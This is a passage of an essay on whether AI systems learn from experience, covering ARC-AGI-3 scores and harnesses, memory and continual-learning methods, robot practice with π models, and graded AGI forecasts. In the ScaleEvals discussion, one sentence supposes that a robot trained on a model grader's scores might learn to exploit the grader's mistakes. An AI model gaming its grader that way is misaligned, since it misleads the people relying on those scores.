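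The second argument assumes that mistakes are permanent, but R1-Zero learned to notice and correct some of its own. As with a car that copies a good driver, the argument holds only if the learner can't recover. The first argument is harder to assess, because bytes are a poor measure of useful information. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and children who are born blind still learn to speak and reason. LeCun proposes a model that learns from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen in abstract terms rather than in every detail. His case is stronger for machines that have to move around a kitchen than for those that only have to write programs.

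### ARC-AGI-3: small worlds without instructions

Most of these arguments fail to distinguish two abilities: learning an unfamiliar world by acting in it, and keeping what one has learned. ARC-AGI-3 tests the first. It was released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation's François Chollet, who created the original ARC puzzles in 2019, and his colleagues. Their earlier tests showed a few examples of a pattern on a grid and asked for the next one, while ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since the series began.

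Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. She gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The designers also left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures. A person playing Montezuma's Revenge can recognise the key and guess what it is for, but here she can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, motion and other beings with goals.

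The designers tried to ensure that luck and repetition wouldn't help. They aimed for levels that a player pressing buttons at random would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They also checked whether one short program could solve two different games, which would mean the games were too alike. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the foundation keeps the rest private for testing.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this test, and doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

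The score depends on how many actions a player needs, counting both exploration and the final solution. If a good human player completes a level in $h$ actions and the machine in $a$, the machine's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

The human figure comes from the upper middle of the people who completed the level. A machine that needs twice as many actions as that gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so perfect play on only the first three gives 40%. The time a machine spends reasoning doesn't affect its score. A machine can score low either because it didn't finish levels or because it used too many actions, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that it solved 30% of the games.

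At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation examined 160 runs by the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and that both stayed below 1%. Scores then rose very quickly.

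| Model and date of result | Standard harness | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.16% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100.00% |

The highest scores for October and November come from ARC Prize's results page. The Standard scores for those months come from a news report, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and are less certain. The July result, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), covers only one level of reasoning effort because the foundation had little time for testing.

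### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions. In July 2026, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the benchmark's official harness had caused much of OpenAI's models' poor performance. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had access to a record of its moves and its brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

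OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing the record with a summary when it grew too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result. The public games are also easier than the private ones used for official scores, so 38.3% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.16%.

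In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model itself writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker, which for Astra are preserved reasoning and summaries of long records.

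With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9% at high effort and 96.7% with its separate reasoning stage switched off. On the cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times faster with the adapter.

The stored parameters were the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference has to come from how the harness handled Astra's memory and reasoning between moves. After each move, the Standard harness leaves Astra with only its own notes to go by. This may explain why, oddly, Astra did better on that harness with no separate reasoning (35.2%) than with a low amount (17.5%). Without separate reasoning, it may have worked things out in the visible notes, which the harness kept.

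The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting that companies will use different settings, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

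The adapter didn't tell Astra how to play. Other harnesses can, but the foundation showed early on how poorly such help carries over. Researchers designed one harness around three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. This is the old problem of task-specific engineering, now in the harness. General memory features, by contrast, are just as useful for programming or office work. Kriuk's complaint that adapting large models only moves the human choices elsewhere therefore applies well to game-specific harnesses but much less to general memory features.

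### How much Astra learned

Astra used its experience very efficiently. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games, and says it was wrong. In its notes, Astra recorded each game's rules, the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the next steps of its plan in a compact notation of its own. In another test, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and added programs to handle combat and moving guards as these appeared. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

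All this is learning through interaction as the first section defined it, and it took far less practice than DQN or EfficientZero needed. However, Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

It's less clear how unfamiliar the games were. A secret test set stops a company from training on the same games, but the company can still make thousands of similar ones. The foundation thinks this happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or on purpose. One of Google's Gemini 3 models used the puzzles' own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. After Opus 5's jump, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that independent tests suggested narrower gains, and that Anthropic hadn't explained the improvement.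 Practice on many small puzzle games would teach a model how to explore such games, which is a narrower skill than learning how any new world works.

The low scores in March may have been just as misleading, by understating the models' ability to learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) made text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test in March, cleared every level of all five without being told the rules, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of moves. The text versions aren't exact copies, since some of the puzzles are spatial, and five games are a small sample. But the results suggest that part of what looked like an inability to learn was difficulty with grids. The rise from 0.50% to 99.9% in six months therefore probably came from a mix of better learning, better vision, better memory and more relevant practice, and nobody has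 published figures that separate them.

The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals. The games also wait for the player to act and allow moves to be undone, unlike a task such as heating milk on a hob. Astra's parameters didn't change during the test. It learned each game within its current input, and the test didn't require it to keep that knowledge for the following month. The results are therefore good evidence against the view that text-trained models can't learn from their own actions, but almost no evidence against Patel's complaint about employees.

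### Making the learning last

The simplest remedy is to let the model write things down. In *Voyager* (2023), Guanzhi Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. When the system worked out how to do something, it saved the solution as a short program that it could later look up and combine with others. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier systems of this kind, and it could use its saved programs in a newly generated world.

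In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a series of puzzles that involve making 24 from four given numbers, and let it keep notes between them. Its success rate rose from about 10% to 99% because it found that a short program could solve them all and recorded this in its notes. This is lasting improvement from experience during use, though on a task that required only one discovery.

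Notes become harder to manage as they grow. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), by Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, describes a model that repeatedly rewrote its notes about using a set of apps. At one point it had 18,282 tokens of notes and an accuracy of 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes. The team got better results by adding and correcting separate entries instead of rewriting everything. Faisal reports that in the winning paper in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, the model instead had its complete history and could search it with code.

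Written memory is practical because people can read it and delete mistakes. It seems less suited to skills such as playing the saxophone, where the student herself has to change, not just her notes. This is the argument for updating the model's parameters during use.

Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), with a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage, writes notes on the facts and implications that follow from it, and trains on those notes. It then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write the kinds of notes that lead to better answers.

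A small model got 32.7% of the questions right before any update. Training on the passage alone raised its score only to 33.5%, and adding notes the model wrote without SEAL's training raised it to 39.7%. After SEAL trained the model to write better notes, it scored 47.0%, slightly more than with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1 (46.3%). But when the team made successive updates, the model increasingly forgot what it had learned from earlier passages, as McCloskey and Cohen had found with neural networks in 1989. Testing each set of notes also took 30 to 45 seconds, because it required a separate round of training.

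A model may forget less if each update changes only a small part of it. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues tested this on a model with a large bank of memory slots. For each batch of new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts activated much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on general questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training on the same facts, and it learned the new facts equally well.

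*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, uses a model's in-context learning to train the model itself. One copy of the model sees a demonstration, and a second copy learns to behave like the first without seeing it. The second copy trains on its own attempts, so the updates stay close to what it already does. In the team's experiments, one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. This is still far less than learning through a year at work, where the model would also have to decide which experiences to learn from.

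The third route changes the design of the model. An ordinary language model adjusts its handling of the current input with every token, but its stored parameters stay fixed after training. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, proposes a range of update speeds between these extremes. Some parts of the network update after a few tokens, others after many more, and the slowest hardly ever.

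This responds to the trade-off between adapting quickly and remembering, because a model with several speeds doesn't have to use the same one for both. The team's test model, Hope, did somewhat better than an ordinary design of the same size on language and common-sense tests, and handled long inputs better. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of commercial models, and the tests don't measure whether a model can accumulate experience over months.

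Even a perfect method for continual learning would create problems for the company using it. The company can now test one set of parameters and offer it to millions of customers. If each customer's copy learned separately, the company would have to store the differences and check whether any copy had learned something harmful. Waymo avoids the same problem by keeping its cars' policy fixed between releases. Commercial models therefore lack continual learning partly because of technical limits and partly because companies choose to leave it out, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason matters.

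### Long tasks and experienced workers

If models can't learn on the job, one might expect them to fail at long tasks, in which early discoveries matter later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to models. They fitted a curve to the results, which is roughly

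$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs. The model's horizon $h$ is the length of task that it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $h$ was about an hour and $k$ close to 1, so its estimated chance was 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour one. The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works.

From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR put GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320, and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. It later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to 20%. In May it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

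The lack of continual learning hasn't prevented rapid progress on tasks that take a person a day or two. A model can keep that much work in its input, with notes or summaries where necessary. But a 50% chance of success is too low for most jobs, and METR's tasks come with clear instructions and usually an automatic check. METR found that models did worse on tasks that were untidy in the way ordinary work is.

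It matters even more here which people the models are compared with. METR's timings come from skilled people who are new to the project. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might take a maintainer one to three. That difference is what an employee gains from learning on the job. METR's tests start the model afresh each time, so they don't measure whether a model can gain it too. To find out, researchers would have to compare a model's hundredth task on a project with its first.

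## Robots that learn from their own experience

A robot practising in a kitchen has no automatic restart or score, and its surroundings can change while it decides what to do, unlike in ARC-AGI-3's games. Even so, robots can improve at a physical task by practising it, sometimes within hours, although people still set up the practice, judge the results and tidy up afterwards.

### The price of a physical trial

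A computer can run many fast copies of a game at once, but a robot arm has to move in real time. At one trial a minute, day and night, a million trials take one robot

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{60 \times 24} \approx 694 \text{ days}.$$

A hundred robots would finish in about 7 days, but they would need the same total amount of human help. If a person spends 30 seconds putting the objects back after each trial, a million trials require about 8,300 hours of tidying, or four years of full-time work. Somebody also has to decide whether each trial succeeded.

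*ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) describes manual resets and human grading as bottlenecks even for testing robots, which takes far fewer trials than training them. In its system, one AI model invents each task, the robot starts with the objects wherever the last task left them, and another model grades the result. The grader agreed with people 90.7% of the time, which was enough to rank five policies in nearly the same order as manual tests did. But a robot that learned from such grades might also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

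Each failure also takes effort and causes wear, as *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out. If one trial in 10,000 broke something, a million trials would break about 100 things. And a robot that explored with random movements, as DQN did in Breakout, could hurt anyone nearby.

### Grasping robots, a cube and a language model

In 2018 Google researchers showed with QT-Opt that reinforcement learning could work on real robots at a large scale. Seven robot arms learned to pick objects out of bins, and the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that they made more than 580,000 practice grasps. The trained policy succeeded in 96% of attempts to grasp objects it had not practised with. The task suited this method unusually well because a camera could check whether the gripper held something, and dropping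 the object back into the bin reset the scene. After a task such as cooking dinner, the kitchen would have to be reset separately before the robot could try again.

In 2019, OpenAI avoided physical practice by training a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network learned the finger movements. As the network improved, the training software varied the simulated world more and more, changing the cube's size, the friction and gravity, so that the real hand would be just one more variation. After about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the solution took 15 turns and 20% when it took 26. But the engineers had built a simulator for one hand and one cube, and it is much harder to simulate wet dough or a crumpled shirt.

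Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) used knowledge from the web instead. The researchers trained a model that had already learned from images and text on recordings of robots, so that it would output movements as if they were words. It could then follow instructions involving ideas missing from the robot recordings, such as picking out the extinct animal from a group of toys. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. It didn't acquire new kinds of movement from the web, and it learned by imitation, not from its own attempts.

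### From an instruction to a movement

RT-2 is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. The American company Physical Intelligence has built a series of these models. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe how one of them works:

1. Software turns the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put away the dishes" into tokens.
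2. The model predicts a suitable next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller part of the network, called the action expert, uses the images and the subtask to produce a short series of movements.
4. The robot carries out some of these movements, takes new pictures and continues from there.

If $o$ is what the robot observes, $\ell$ the instruction, $\hat\ell$ the subtask and $a$ the series of movements, the model's policy is

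$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\,\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell).$$

The division helps because the two parts can learn from different material. Web pages and spoken instructions can teach the model that dirty plates go in the sink, while recordings of other robots teach it how to grip a plate. In the next version, π0.6, each series contains 50 commands and lasts one second. According to Xu and colleagues, the robot might carry out the first 20 before looking again.

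The action expert has to produce one workable movement rather than an average of what people did in the recordings. If half of them reached round a mug on the left and half on the right, the average movement would knock it over. During training, the software therefore mixes recorded movements with random noise, and the network learns to predict the difference between the two. When the robot is working, the action expert starts with pure noise and removes it in small steps until one plausible movement remains.

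π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in real homes, but 97.6% of its examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and the web. Black and colleagues tested it in homes that were not in its training data. It could clean a kitchen or bedroom there, working for 10 to 15 minutes on a general instruction. This is a strong result on distribution shift. But the model's parameters didn't change during the visit, so π0.5 was no better at using the kitchen when it left than when it arrived.

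### Practice and corrections: π∗0.6

When a robot only imitates people, small mistakes can build up as Ross and Bagnell described. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence trained a model to improve from its own attempts. They call the method RECAP:

1. Train a general model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then on demonstrations of the chosen task.
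2. Let the robot attempt the task many times. On some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong.
3. Have people label each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Train a second network, the value function, to estimate how many steps remain until success.
5. Use these estimates to mark each action as good or bad, retrain the model on everything with the marks included, and repeat from step 2.

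The value function deals with credit assignment. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. If $V$ is minus the estimated number of steps remaining, the advantage of the actions taken over the next $N$ steps is

$$A = -N + V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}.$$

Suppose the robot is making coffee and the estimate is 5,000 steps. It grips the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, and 50 steps later the estimate is 4,900. The advantage is $-50 - 4{,}900 + 5{,}000 = 50$, so the grip saved time. If the robot had gripped it at a bad angle and the estimate had risen to 5,200, the advantage would be −250. Training would mark the grip as bad, even though the robot would not get stuck until later, when it tried to lock the portafilter into the machine.

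The model trains on both good and bad actions, labelled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input. Corrections by experts are always labelled positive. When the robot is working, the model always gets the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that was associated with good results in training. Robots trained on the same recordings with two standard reinforcement learning methods folded far fewer T-shirts per hour.

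| Task | Time limit | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections | Over 90% success after one round; 50% more successes per hour after two |
| Fold a T-shirt from a difficult position, collar up | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections | 97% success |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and labelling; twice as many successes per hour |
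| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Attempts with and without corrections | Over 90% success; more than twice as many successes per hour |

In the hardest laundry test, which used button-up shirts, the robots also more than doubled their successes per hour, but their success rate stayed below 90%. Practice didn't always help immediately. The robots assembled fewer boxes per hour after the first round of practice than before it, and improved only after the second.

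These are far fewer attempts than QT-Opt used. Even if every attempt used the full 200 seconds, 300 of them would take four robots a little over four hours. One round of box practice would take up to 160 robot-hours. The robots could learn this quickly because the model had already learned from demonstrations how to see, reach and grip.

Amin and colleagues report that people still scored the attempts, corrected some of them and reset the scene. The robots explored mainly through random variation in what they already did, which works only if the starting policy is fairly good. They didn't learn while they moved. Instead, engineers collected a batch of attempts, retrained the model and ran it on the robots again. Each round of training started again from the general model, to keep errors from building up, and produced a model specialised in one task. A robot that had learned to fold shirts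 therefore didn't go on to learn to make coffee while keeping its earlier skill.

### Faster practice and broader models

RL Token, by Xu and colleagues, let robots learn from practice more quickly. The researchers trained the large model on a small number of demonstrations, then froze it and compressed its view of the scene into a short list of numbers. A second network, small enough to update during practice, learned to slightly adjust the movements that the large model proposed. Within minutes to a few hours, robots got better at fiddly jobs such as plugging in an Ethernet cable. Success at inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%, and robots did the hardest parts of some tasks up to three times as fast. However, a person still told the robot whether each attempt had worked, and the remaining 35% failure rate with screws is too high for most workplaces.

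Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tried to put such experience back into a general model. They trained it on demonstrations, failed attempts and recordings of robots that had practised with reinforcement learning, and labelled this data for speed, quality and mistakes. They report that, without extra training for the task, π0.7 could use an espresso machine about as well as the specialists. They also report that it folded T-shirts with a type of robot that had no laundry in its training data, and did so as well as expert human operators did on their first tries with that robot.

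π0.7 can also take spoken coaching. A person can talk the robot through putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, and engineers can then use the recorded instructions to train the part that picks subtasks, so that the robot can do the job alone. This is closer to how a cook learns her way round a friend's kitchen, although the coach does most of the exploring. All these results come from the company that sells the models.

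Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, introduced in March 2025, also combines a general model with robot recordings. In the company's tests, the model exceeded 70% success on seven of eight short new tasks with up to 100 demonstrations. With more specialised training, it averaged 79% on longer tasks, including folding an origami fox and packing a lunch box. A later version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, added a separate model that plans the steps. Both companies' models can learn a task from a modest amount of data, but Google DeepMind's published results mostly concern learning from people's demonstrations, whereas π∗0.6 also improved from its own attempts. The robots, tasks and time limits differ too much to judge which model is better from their success rates.

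### An outside test in 124 places

The strongest outside evidence from 2026 is much less favourable. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language-action models and three general AI models between 17 September and 28 October. Paid operators worked at 124 sites in Singapore, Malaysia and China, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. An operator invented a task using whatever objects were there, and two systems attempted it one after the other on the same robot, without the operator knowing which systems they were.

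After 5,699 such comparisons, no system had succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories of task, such as picking things up or handling cloth. Together, the systems completed 30.7% of attempts at tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, sold mainly for work on computers, completed on average 11 and 12 percentage points more of the task, respectively, than the specialised robot models they were compared with. Grok 4.7 did worse than the specialised models it was compared with. General knowledge therefore helps a robot a good deal. But Astra, despite its success at ARC-AGI-3, was among the systems that stayed within the 13% limit, and Moravec's paradox still describes these machines fairly well.

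A separate part of the study gave the five specialised models 100 demonstrations of each task. π0.5 then succeeded in 84% of trials with a single research arm and 93.6% with a pair of arms. On a walking humanoid, none of the models completed any of five tasks in about 625 trials. People had recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so the higher scores measure how well the models learn a prepared task, not how they cope with a new place. The models also ranked differently on these two abilities. On the single arm, π0.5 came last of the five without demonstrations and first with them.

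The study isn't fully independent, because several of its researchers also worked on MolmoAct2, one of the models tested. MolmoAct2 came first among the specialised models in every category of the test without demonstrations. Hiding the systems' names from the operators reduces this concern, but two of the robots used training data from the MolmoAct2 project, which may have given that model an advantage. More importantly for learning from experience, Nguyen and colleagues didn't let any robot practise, so their results show how badly robots do on a first attempt in an ordinary place, but not how quickly they could improve there. They also didn't test π∗0.6, π0.7 or Gemini Robotics.

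### Demonstrations and paying customers

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) includes recordings of the robot folding 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home and assembling 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. It reports that the espresso run lasted 18 hours, from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., while the research paper gives 13 hours. Long recordings are good evidence that a robot can keep working, but nobody outside the company chose the tasks or counted the failed runs.

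Commercial use is a different kind of test, because customers pay for finished work. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by Weave and Ultra, two companies that use its models. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack orders in American warehouses.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's laboratory test | π∗0.6 folding T-shirts and shorts | Over 90% success after practice | People scored attempts and reset the scene |
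| Company demonstration | π∗0.6 making espresso | 13 or 18 hours of work | None reported during the run |
| Paid deployment | Ultra's robots with π0.6 | A full shift at 96.4% autonomy | Remote staff stepped in |
| Outside test without demonstrations | Eight systems in RoboColosseum | At most 13% success in any category | Operators set up and judged the tasks |

If Ultra's 96.4% is a share of working time, remote staff controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Both accounts come from companies with an interest in looking successful, and a packing station is far more orderly than a kitchen. Still, robots that needed constant human help would be hard to sell.

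The robots in these two businesses used models that engineers had trained by imitation. They improve with use because recordings of their work help train the next version. Adding Weave's recordings to the general training data halved interventions per load. But as with driverless cars, people collect the experience and decide when to retrain. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its models through a test service that lets customers train a model on their own recordings, which could speed up this cycle.

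### Whether Rohrer's robot exists yet

Brandon Rohrer's milestone was a demonstration of a robot learning from experience in a complex and unstructured environment. On a loose reading, a robot meets it by improving at a real task through its own attempts, with objects that vary between attempts. π∗0.6 did this in 2025. If a bin of jumbled objects counts as unstructured, QT-Opt did it in 2018. Both dates are well before 2032, the year by which Rohrer's guesses implied a 50% chance of reaching the milestone.

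A strict reading of the milestone requires the robot to learn in an unfamiliar place that nobody has prepared, without an expert standing by. No published result meets this, though robots now have most of the separate abilities needed. π0.5 worked in new homes but didn't learn there, and π∗0.6 had already learned to fold laundry before it went to a new home. The strict reading is probably closer to what Rohrer meant, since he expected such a robot only about 20 years before human-level AI, and his wording is about the environment as much as the learning.

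A fair test would use 20 homes that appear in no training data, with ten ordinary tasks in each, such as unloading the dishwasher. Each home would get two identical robots, one that learns and one whose policy stays fixed. For four weeks the residents could explain things and tidy up as they would for a guest, but no engineer could provide demonstrations or take control. Outside judges who didn't know which robot was which would then test both. They would also retest both robots on tasks from the first week to see whether the learning robot had forgotten them.

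Skilled people should attempt the robot's tasks by remote control, as they did for *RoboDojo* (2026), a test with 18 real tasks on three kinds of robot. If a person with over 1,500 hours of practice can't unload the dishwasher with the robot's grippers, the robot's own failure is weak evidence of how well it learns.

The number of trials matters as well. Suppose the fixed robot succeeds half the time and the learning robot 70% of the time. With 25 trials each, the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be luck. With one trial of every task in every home, or 200 for each policy, it is about four times the standard error. Spreading these trials over 20 homes is better than running all 200 in one, since a robot might do well in a single kitchen just because its cupboards have large handles.

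## What the gap implies for dates in forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Rohrer's prediction about a robot is one of many from Kruel's interviews that people can now check. A few of the dates have passed, and others fall within the next five years.

### Grading the forecasts of 2011 and 2012

Several of Kruel's respondents gave dates for a machine roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Four respondents' answers imply very different chances for 2025 or 2026. One way to grade them is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Here $p$ is the stated chance, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

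| Researcher | Stated chance | Score if no such machine exists | Score if one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 90% by 2025 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Monica Anderson | 50% by 2026 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Eray Ozkural | 10% by 2025 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Kevin Korb | Under 10% before 2050 | Under 0.01 | Over 0.81 |

The grades depend on whether such a machine exists, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Models are now very good at mathematics problems and at programming tasks that take a person a day or two. But scientists and engineers also run projects for months and get better at them as they go, which current tests hardly measure. As of late 2026, it seems that no such machine exists yet. If so, Loosemore was badly overconfident, and Korb has the best score of these four so far. Korb's score could still get much worse, because he also gave less than a 10% chance that one would arrive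 in the next 23 years.

Other optimistic forecasts will soon reach their dates. Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, also interviewed Abram Demski, then a doctoral student, who gave even odds of human-level AI by 2027 but said that his numbers changed by a factor of about two whenever he reconsidered them. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, the researchers Pei Wang and J. Storrs Hall both gave 2030. Wang's forecast will be hard to grade even then, because he meant a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, regardless of what it can do.

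At the end of 2011, Shane Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He also made a more specific prediction, that he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, more than two years late and without hearing. Legg has since said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a machine would count as AGI if people tried and failed to find a cognitive task at which it was worse than a person. Machines are still worse than people at learning a job over several months, so his 2028 date remains open.

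Some predictions about language were about right, or even too cautious. Anderson gave a 50% chance that a program would truly understand language as well as a 14-year-old by 2018, and a 90% chance by 2022. GPT-4, released in March 2023, arguably did, depending on what "truly" requires. Donald Loveland, who warned that experts usually expect things too early, thought machines would pass the simplest form of the Turing test in perhaps 20 years, or around 2031. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

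The sceptics have done better where the definition of human-level AI includes physical work. Leo Pape's definition required a machine with a body, and he expected it to take several hundred years. His date is far from being tested, but robots' poor results in unfamiliar places are consistent with a long wait. Nils Nilsson's definition, the ability to do 80% of human jobs, also depends heavily on robots, and he gave a 10% chance of reaching it by 2030. Readers of XiXiDu's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* asked whether each type of job should count equally or in proportion to the number of people who do it. If jobs are weighted by the number of people, office software alone can't meet the definition, because cooks, cleaners, builders, carers and other mainly physical workers make up well over a fifth of the workforce.

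Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona gave no dates, but he was right about which abilities machines would gain first. He told Kruel that "generality is hard, specialization is easy", and that a narrow area of science would be easier for machines than the common sense a home-help robot needs. He also thought Google's cars would probably drive better than people. His description fits 2026 better than most of the forecast dates do, although he didn't foresee that one model would become good at so many kinds of desk work.

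### Tromp and research mathematics

John Tromp forecast that computers in his lifetime would master only well-defined, specialised tasks. He argued that fields such as mathematics need too much real-world understanding and social interaction, and this stated reason makes his forecast easier to test.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI, is a fairly direct test of this. The best model solved about 5% of the problems when Epoch released them in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

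Tromp could reply that every problem in the set is well defined and has an answer that a program can check. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, invent new concepts and persuade each other that an idea matters. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Quanta Magazine recorded three mathematicians discussing what recent AI-generated proofs show and what will happen to the more creative parts of mathematics.

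Still, the problems come from many branches of mathematics and are meant to be hard for specialists. A machine that solves nearly all of them is not "specialised" in the way a chess program is. It also reached that level without the social interaction that Tromp considered necessary. So he was probably wrong about solving mathematical problems, only 15 years into a forecast that covered about 40. His reason is still a good one for experimental science, which requires finding out what happens in the world.

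### How current forecasts treat the gap

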